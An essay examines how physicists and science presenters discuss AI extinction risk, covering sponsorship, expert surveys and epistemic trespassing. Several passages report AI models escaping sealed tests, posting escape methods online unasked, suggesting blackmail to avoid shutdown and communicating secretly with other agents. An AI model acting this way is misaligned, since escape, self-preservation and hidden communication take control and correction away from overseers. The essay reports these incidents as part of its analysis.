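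The industry is also spending money to oppose people who warn of AI catastrophe. According to The Washington Post, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call them "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. ControlAI is therefore unlikely to be a front for the whole industry. A link with Anthropic is more plausible, because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most important AI safety donors, were early investors in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, doesn't think advocates are raising the alarm to help the companies, but he told the Post that many risk being too cozy with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

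Green told his critics that he wants to show viewers a range of opinions. He pointed out that his personal channel had carried unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype as well as with Soares and Senator Bernie Sanders. This is a better reply to the charge that he is a propagandist than to the complaint about SciShow, because a viewer who watches only the sponsored episode doesn't see that range.

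### Hossenfelder's offer

In early September 2026 Hossenfelder released a video called "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". By 6 September, Worrall (2026) had covered it on the blog Watts Up With That? under the same title, with a summary that mentioned "murky motives, politics, underhand tactics and unexpected twists". This account relies on the video's title, which leaves out who made the offer, how much it was for and what she would have had to say. She presumably turned it down, since she would be unlikely to announce the offer this way if she had taken the money.

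The offer may have come from ControlAI, which had already approached Brown, but other groups also pay for videos about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme, and a budget of $100,000 a month appears on its application form. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks if 60 per cent of what they make in that time is about AI's effects on society. Advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

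A sponsor's influence depends heavily on the terms of the offer. The Frame Fellowship's condition concerns the subject, and a creator could meet it with videos about jobs. A sponsor who supplies a script has much more influence, and one who requires the presenter to predict extinction is paying for a conclusion. Hossenfelder's title, taken literally, describes this last arrangement, but titles are often simplified, and hers would fit an offer to sponsor a video about extinction risk almost as well.

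The title doesn't state her opinion about catastrophe either, since someone can refuse to be paid for saying something and still think it is true, or partly true. Watts Up With That? is an odd place to find a warning about funding, because it publishes arguments against mainstream climate science. Many people who make such arguments claim that climate scientists say what their grants require, although the planet has kept warming regardless of who funds the measurements.

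### What payment shows about a claim

Medicine has the best evidence that payment makes a difference. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared existing studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results. Doctors respond by looking harder at how the company designed the study and whether it withheld other results, rather than concluding that the drugs don't work.

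A viewer can treat a sponsored video in the same way. Whether Hinton signed a statement about extinction doesn't depend on who paid Green to mention it. Payment matters more where the viewer has to trust the presenter, especially over what to leave out. For example, Miotti told Farina that Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped from a sealed test computer while the engineers were on a break, and had emailed one of them to gloat. According to Anthropic's report on the model, the testers had instructed it to try to escape and to send a message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure websites, which nobody had asked it to do. That is still worrying, but it differs from Miotti's account. There is no sign that anybody paid for the interview, so such omissions can also come from a campaigner's sincere enthusiasm.

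Payment also makes it hard to tell how many presenters agree. Suppose a campaign group approaches 50 presenters, and 30 refuse because they think the warnings are exaggerated. If 14 of the other 20 accept, viewers will see 14 warnings and no refusals. Even if all 14 are sincere and the sponsor changed nobody's mind, the audience will get a badly mistaken idea of what science presenters think. These numbers are invented, except that ControlAI did make 14 videos with creators. Brown's account of being approached and Hossenfelder's title are useful because they reveal some of the refusals.

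Viewers who share ControlAI's fears have noticed the problem too. One commenter on a copy of Rational Animations' post on the forum LessWrong, *RA x ControlAI video*, liked the video but wished it had ended with general advice instead of asking people to support one organisation. The commenter thought this risked betraying viewers' trust. The person who replied conceded that a general ending would have aged better, because the video would not have depended on ControlAI's reputation.

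Presenters face pressure to attract viewers as well as pressure from sponsors. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species covers AI risk, told an audience in Berkeley about a video that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in the paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. Sceptics have the same incentive, and "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us" and "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway" are both very clickable titles.

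Funding for the other side deserves the same scrutiny, and there is far more of it. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's media programme would take over 80 years to spend that much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the political group spends on elections and the media programme on videos. But if a sponsor's interest were enough to refute a message, this would count more against the claim that AI is safe than against the claim that it is dangerous.

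None of this spending is evidence about what AI will do. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Washington Post that the money on both sides has polarised the field. She said policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her version of the distraction claim is more careful than Brown's, because it blames the fight over extinction and doesn't require the warnings to be false. Miotti replied to Farina that society has to deal with all of these problems, and that the companies gain when people set the problems against each other.

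### The argument after Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, a few days after Hossenfelder's video, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, though he considered the current models low-risk.

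PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) presented the warnings as coming from within the industry. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously, but for many critics the industry source was the main reason for suspicion. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI attract press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the damage the companies do to the environment. The news site Zeteo published the essay the day after an opposing one by Soares. The science writer Philip Ball also blamed the industry for such stories in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

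Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, described a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic. She also cited a report that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or at most a few months. Such a short tenure matters if Coxon is a witness to what happens inside the company, and it means Coxon gave up less by resigning than they would have after several years there. It does not weaken Hubinger's estimate, though Hubinger still works for Anthropic and so has a financial interest in how people see the company.

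Warnings from people who quit AI companies are hard to explain as marketing. A company gains little when a former employee tells 110 million viewers that it is gambling with their lives. The warning may make the company's products seem powerful, but it also gives politicians a reason to restrict them.

Other critics wanted evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without identifying specific negligence that somebody could correct. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because the post contained no private information about what they had done. This criticism is fair when applied to the accusation of recklessness, since a former employee should be able to say how a company is behaving dangerously. The claim that future systems could kill everyone is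 different. Nobody can document an accident that hasn't happened, so that claim has to be judged on the kind of argument that Soares makes.

The following week, on 17 September, OpenAI released details of six incidents that it called unexpected or concerning. According to TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), AI had variously made up facts, communicated secretly with other agents and told itself to "feel no obligation to be subservient" to humans. Making up facts is an old and much more ordinary fault. Soares's fourth claim was that people may be unable to correct an AI, and the secret communication is the most relevant to it because people can't correct what they don't know about.

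In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligent AI at once instead of waiting for another warning shot.

### Hossenfelder, Collier and Kaku

Three of the best-known commentators have added little about catastrophe since the resignation. Hossenfelder's position is still set out most fully in her 2024 article, where she accepted that AI would soon outsmart humans but thought people using it to seize power were the more urgent danger. Her video on the offer of money predates Coxon's post, so it can't be a response to it. Farina and Hossenfelder may agree more than their titles suggest, because both expect AI to become more capable than people and consider controlling it a serious problem.

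Collier doesn't appear to have ever given an opinion on extinction, even during the September surge. Kaku doesn't seem to have said anything new on the subject either. His most recent known position, from December 2025, is that AI is equal parts threat and opportunity, which is vague enough to be compatible with Coxon's post and with most of the replies to it.

### Whether Tyson wants a ban

Several reports have presented Tyson as campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reported that he was calling for a global treaty to ban its development. The reports are based on the last minutes of a debate he chaired in March 2026, which circulated online as a short clip.

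The clip is genuine, but the full transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* shows that Tyson's position is a little more complicated. He had just said that he had to agree with Soares, and then recalled that the two sides in the Cold War negotiated because they knew a nuclear exchange would kill everyone. He was fairly confident that people would come to the table again as the dangers of AI "become more and more real". The museum punctuates the famous words, that this branch of AI is lethal and that no one should build it, as part of what he imagined those people saying. But he went on to say in his own voice that everyone needs to agree to it by treaty. The reports are therefore right that he supports a ban, but they leave out that he wanted the rest of AI to continue and that he was predicting a ban as well as calling for one.

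Tyson's later appearances are milder. In May his programme StarTalk had the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as a guest. Pangambam (2026), in *StarTalk*, titled the transcript "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)", which is Lanier's slogan and shouldn't be counted as Tyson's opinion. At the end of August Tyson played a game called "Neil or No Neil" on Fox News and speculated with the panel about whether technology can surpass human intelligence. Addvensky (2026), in *Neil deGrasse Tyson*, headlined the segment "Get AI To Solve Its Own Problem". That sounds like the idea Tyson had mocked when Schmidt proposed it in March, although a headline is poor evidence of what Tyson meant.

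On 17 September TMZ stopped Tyson in New York and asked about the warnings from Coxon and others. He acknowledged a risk of AI "taking us all over", but thought the technology had too many good uses to shut down. He wanted guardrails on what he called the "edge" of AI, and called on chief executives and world leaders to prevent mutual assured destruction. TMZ presented this as Tyson telling worried people to calm down.

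The two positions are consistent if by the edge he means the branch he called lethal in March. But guardrails are a weaker demand than a treaty against building it, and TMZ didn't report him repeating his call for a treaty. The safest reading is that he supports a ban on superintelligence and opposes one on AI, and that his emphasis depends on which one he thinks he is being asked about.

The nuclear comparison is also less encouraging than Tyson makes it sound. Deterrence worked because both governments believed that launching their missiles would mean their own destruction. A company that expects to control its superintelligence doesn't believe that building it would be suicidal. Soares said at the debate that people at the laboratories think there is a good chance the technology kills everybody, but each feels obliged to build it because he believes he is better than the next guy. Hiroshima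 had also shown both governments that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. If comparable proof of superintelligence's dangers arrives only when a system is too capable to stop, people who wait for the dangers to become real will be too late to prevent them.

A treaty might be easier to enforce than sceptics suppose. TechRadar's writer objected that AI, unlike bombs, is software that slips across borders. Miotti answers that the chips it runs on don't slip across so easily. Nvidia designs most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those, using machines that come mostly from the Netherlands. Countries that signed could inspect each other's data centres and refuse chips to any country that stayed out, much as they now monitor uranium stocks. Soares thought this would be easier than nuclear arms control.

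Better algorithms would make a treaty based on chips harder to enforce every year. If they keep improving by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in four years. Inspectors can easily find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they would have much more trouble finding one that fits in an ordinary warehouse. The treaty would have to set tighter limits over time or accept that it would only delay such systems.

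## What a physicist's authority adds and what it distorts

Most viewers can't check whether a treaty on chips would work or whether a neural network has goals, so they have to decide whom to believe. Physicists start with an advantage because people think physics is difficult and physicists are clever. Philosophers have studied when experts deserve this kind of trust, mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

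### Experts outside their field

People commit what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing when they judge questions in a field where they lack the experts' training or evidence. His main example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud, and vitamin pill makers helped pay for his campaign. Another of Ballantyne's examples is Tyson, who has called philosophy useless.

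Judging the risk of AI catastrophe takes expertise from several fields, just as explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes geologists and climatologists as well as people who study fossils. Soares's four claims concern how capable AI will become, what aims training produces, how secure the world's computers and laboratories are, and how well companies and governments respond to trouble. Nobody is an expert on all of these, so anyone with a confident opinion about the whole argument, including Soares, is judging some things outside their expertise.

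Ballantyne considers three defences for experts who judge questions outside their own field. They can argue that the other field has no evidence worth knowing, as most people would say of astrology; that their own evidence already settles the question; or that their skills carry over. Physicists are most likely to use the third, because they have general training in mathematics and careful reasoning.

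Experiments on learning give some reason to doubt that skill in one field carries over to another. Skills carry over less well the more the tasks differ. In one experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when researchers moved an underwater target they were shooting at, but the second task was almost the same as the first. Brazilian children who did sums in their heads while selling food in the street couldn't do similar sums on paper at school. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

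Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field, keep to questions their own field can answer, or work with people who have the knowledge they lack. He also allows experts to make conditional claims. Hossenfelder was well within her competence when she said, in effect, that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about a hundred power plants. Whether an intelligence explosion needs such a cluster is a question about AI research, and she was trespassing when she concluded that the explosion wasn't near.

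Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they know how and to whom to defer. By that standard, Tyson did better on AI than on philosophy, because he questioned a panel that included both Soares and Schmidt before giving his opinion. The economics writer Noah Smith asks in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question matters for AI catastrophe because several groups claim the subject and none has an undisputed right to it.

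### Testing Hossenfelder against Aschenbrenner

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Hossenfelder's 2024 article on Aschenbrenner's forecast is a convenient test case because Hossenfelder and Aschenbrenner both wrote down their reasons, and more than two years have passed since then.

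A layperson can check some of the arguments, such as the one about the number of power plants. Others require specialist knowledge, and for those Goldman suggests watching whether each side answers the other's points. Hossenfelder reported Aschenbrenner's proposals to drill gas wells for energy and to collect data with robots. She also agreed that AI would improve its own algorithms, but she didn't address his best answer to her, which was that it could do so on existing chips. Aschenbrenner does slightly better on this test, although he had 165 pages in which to anticipate objections and she was writing a single article.

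Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because their opinions may not be independent. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. If you started at even odds, hearing that she believes it should move you to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently should move you to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, his agreement adds no evidence and you should stay at 80 per cent. Hossenfelder raised a similar objection in Nautilus, blaming the forecast on "group-thinking in San Francisco and Oxford". The objection also applies to sceptics who get their doubts from one another.

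Neither Hossenfelder nor Aschenbrenner has credentials that cover the question. Her doctorate is in physics, and he was an economics researcher at Oxford before he joined OpenAI, where he could at least see how a leading company develops its models.

As for interests, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research that found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Hossenfelder pointed out that Aschenbrenner's investment firm could benefit if people believe AGI is coming. But an investor also loses money by being wrong. Hossenfelder became known for attacking scientific hype, so she has a reason to find it, and a mistaken forecast would do her little harm.

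Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check the prediction. Aschenbrenner correctly forecast the size of the largest data centre in 2026, but his forecast for 2028 will probably be far too high, as Hossenfelder expected. She didn't foresee how much mathematics models would learn from their own attempts. So her record is better on building things and his is better on what models can learn, a difference that a viewer would miss by asking only which of the two to trust.

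### What AI researchers think

The people who build AI are the obvious experts to ask. In a late-2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because some gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

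Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined because many of the questions were asked from the point of view of people who already believed in the danger. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they worded the question in four ways, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three wordings and 10 per cent for the fourth.

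The exception was the question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human inability to control advanced AI. Its median was twice as high as the median for AI advances causing such an outcome in any way, even though the broader possibility must be at least as likely. Each researcher received only two of the four versions, so the inconsistency may lie between different people's answers, but the medians are clearly not precise estimates.

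*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analyses 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk, 4 per cent named alignment and control, and 11 per cent named malicious use. In all, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

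The table compares these results with three others. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the AAAI's survey of its members. The Harvard figure comes from people who chose to attend an event on the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models Grace's question.

| Who answered | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
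| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| 475 AAAI members | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, slightly reworded | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
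| 241 language models, 2026 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, middle nine-tenths from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The 3 per cent and 5 per cent figures are compatible, though people sometimes cite the first as if it refuted the second. You can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is happening already. Asking for a single greatest worry shows researchers' priorities, not how likely they think the other dangers are.

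The language models agree with one another much more closely than the researchers do. Developers train them on much of the same text, including the published surveys, so their agreement isn't a reason to trust them more. They are a good example of Goldman's non-independent experts.

Both large surveys of researchers are also more than two years old. A newer one suggests growing unease. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But someone might favour a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't measure how many expect extinction.

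Well-known individuals disagree even more than the surveys suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.9 per cent. Both are computer scientists, and their odds differ by a factor of at least ten million. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports recent estimates from people who have worked at the leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

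### Building AI and forecasting its effects

An engineer who designs car engines has no special ability to predict how many people will die on the roads, because that depends on drivers, laws and hospitals as well as cars. AI researchers are in a similar position. They find out within hours or days whether a change to a model worked, but nobody can learn from experience how to forecast human extinction.

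Many AI researchers haven't studied the arguments either. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey by Severin Field in which only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the reason a paperclip machine might resist being switched off. In the same survey, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A researcher who builds AI for a living but has never heard of one of the main arguments for the danger isn't an expert on that danger in Ballantyne's sense.

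Answers about timing were also inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was an even chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast was an even chance by 2116. The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation consists of tasks.

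The form of a question matters even more when the probabilities may be tiny. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked laypeople to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when they had to answer with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to answer in the form "1 in X".

Superforecasters have a better claim to general forecasting skill, and on some questions they expect faster progress than AI experts do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80 per cent success by 2028 on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that, unlike extinction, were settled within a few months or years.

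The surveys establish that extinction isn't a fringe worry among AI researchers, so a commentator who tells viewers that the experts don't take it seriously is wrong. It is also wrong to say that the experts have measured the risk.

### Whether insiders are less reliable

Six days after Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball, who has a doctorate in physics, published a column against the warnings, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But according to its standfirst, most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

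Ball complains that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at a risk of more than 10 per cent. He thinks the number was "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work." The complaint is a good one, since a number without reasons is evidence of little except that Hubinger is worried. But the claim about how probabilities work is too strong. People regularly give probabilities for events that can happen only once, such as an election result, and when good forecasters say 70 per cent, they are right about 70 per cent of the time. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against a record of outcomes in this way.

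Ball also accuses famous insiders of speaking outside their fields. He cites Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which appalls drug developers, and Geoffrey Hinton's claims about consciousness, which appall cognitive scientists. This is Ballantyne's argument, and it is fair, but it also applies to physicists who talk about AI and to Ball himself.

When CNN asked how AI could cause extinction, Coxon mentioned an OpenAI model that had escaped from a sealed test and reached the data platform Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He adds that the operators could have switched it off at any time, "had they been paying attention." That makes the incident less mysterious but no more reassuring, because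 people could lose control of an AI through inattention.

Some people who work in AI say they are surprised by how fast it is progressing. If working in the industry made people exaggerate, one would expect them to be surprised mostly by how slow progress is. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote beside her signature that the speed of progress keeps surprising her, however often she updates her predictions. The signatories also seem unlikely to be promoting their industry, since they are asking for a possible way to slow it. But they work at a handful of companies and hear the same arguments, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems.

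Forecasts that people made before they knew the results are better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions from a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who worry about AI can't judge how fast it is improving, though one good year doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

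General doubts about experts do little to support outsiders. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. If so, insiders have no advantage over outsiders, but that is no reason to trust outsiders more.

### What outsiders can add

Physicists have something to contribute. Most don't depend on AI companies for their salaries, although sponsors have begun to approach those with large channels. They are also used to estimating orders of magnitude, which is how Hossenfelder spotted that the power supply would be a problem.

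Hossenfelder's experience with hype is also useful. Goldman warns that researchers in a whole field may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders find this hard to detect. Hossenfelder spent years accusing particle physicists of doing this to justify larger colliders, so she was quick to notice that someone predicting AGI also made money from it.

But an incentive to exaggerate doesn't show that someone has exaggerated. In particle physics, Hossenfelder could also point to decades of experiments that failed to find the predicted particles. The incentives in AI may be similar, but language models went from failing simple puzzles to proving famous theorems in about three years.

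### A list of failed forecasts

Hossenfelder ended her article with three past predictions by other people. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky thought human-level machines were a few years away. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that the technological singularity, an older name for much the same idea as the intelligence explosion, would happen within 30 years. She concluded that researchers at the forefront of a field usually expect the world to change much faster than it can.

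Simon was wrong, though historians usually date his remark to 1965. It is less clear that Minsky made his prediction, because the best-known version comes from a 1970 magazine article that he said had misquoted him. Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, which was too early. But he also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 hasn't passed.

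The list is also selective, and someone who remembers only the boldest predictions will naturally think that experts are always too bold. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of experts from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Those are cautious answers, and it's too early to call them wrong.

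Sceptics have also made wrong predictions about AI. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2021 forecasters recruited for the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt's project expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of the next year, and it scored 50 per cent. The people who announced in late 2024 and 2025 that AI had hit a wall were also wrong.

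In the two lists, the sceptics' mistakes are mostly about what AI would be able to do, while the enthusiasts' recent mistakes are more often about how quickly it would change ordinary life. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, but hospitals are still hiring them. Hossenfelder's conclusion was about AI changing the world, so it holds up better than her list does.

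The slow spread of AI is less reassuring about catastrophe than about jobs. AI spreads slowly through hospitals partly because regulators have to approve it, insurers have to cover it and doctors have to trust it. Those requirements wouldn't slow a system acting without permission, although a shortage of robots or power plants still would.

### Habits that mislead physicists

Physicists can safely rely on old observations of most things they study, because an electron behaves the same way in 2026 as it did in 2023. Chatbots have changed in that time, so although Carroll's skillet and Hossenfelder's question about Windsor and Toronto were reasonable tests of the models available in 2023, the results are almost no evidence about current ones. The videos stay online, and a viewer who finds one today may not notice its date.

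Physicists are also used to asking for a tested theory, and there isn't one for AI catastrophe. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design their successors. Without a theory, nobody can show whether the process is dangerous or safe, so the lack of one isn't a reason to dismiss the danger.

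Physicists have handled warnings of unprecedented catastrophe better in their own field. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had ever seen that happen, but instead of dismissing it for lack of evidence, Hans Bethe and others calculated how fast the burning gas would lose energy. They tested a bomb only after finding that the fire couldn't sustain itself. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for AI, which makes the physicists' example harder to follow but doesn't justify skipping the question.

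A scientist's authority also makes a guess sound like a result. Kaku gave no calculation for his claim that superintelligent robots were a hundred years away, and Hubinger gave none for his 10 per cent. Even real expertise may not help with such guesses. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

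O'Donovan and colleagues mention a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. This may explain some of the confidence of science presenters, who are usually one step removed. They know enough to follow the subject, but they don't see the failures and surprises that make people in the laboratory hesitate. Carroll advised generalists to hold their opinions modestly, but in the same episode he flatly denied that anyone was close to AGI.

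### Gell-Mann amnesia and what audiences trust

In a 2002 talk, the novelist Michael Crichton described Gell-Mann amnesia, using the example of newspaper readers who spot the mistakes in an article on their own subject and then believe the next article. He had discussed the idea with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and admitted that he used Gell-Mann's name because a famous name would make both himself and the effect seem more important.

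Collier made a video about this problem. *Response to Dr. Collier on AI*, which points out her mistake about mortgages, says she also discussed the opposite one, in which experts pick at every small error in a subject they know. Viewers have to avoid both. A lender who notices the mistake should trust Collier less on financial rules and should probably check her other claims about how companies use AI, but should still trust her on astrophysics. Her fans should be careful not to trust her too much on banks, because her being right about astrophysics is little evidence that she is right about them.

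The evidence for Gell-Mann amnesia is anecdotal. The closest experiment is a 2022 study by Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, who showed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries impressive-sounding nonsense attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. About three-quarters of those told it came from a scientist rated its credibility at or above the middle of the scale, compared with a little over half of those told it came from a guru.

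So people give a scientist credit even for statements with no scientific content. But the comparison was with a guru, so it doesn't show that they would believe a physicist over an AI researcher. A direct test would have a physicist and an AI researcher read the same script about extinction to different viewers, then tell some of the viewers the speaker's field. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind.
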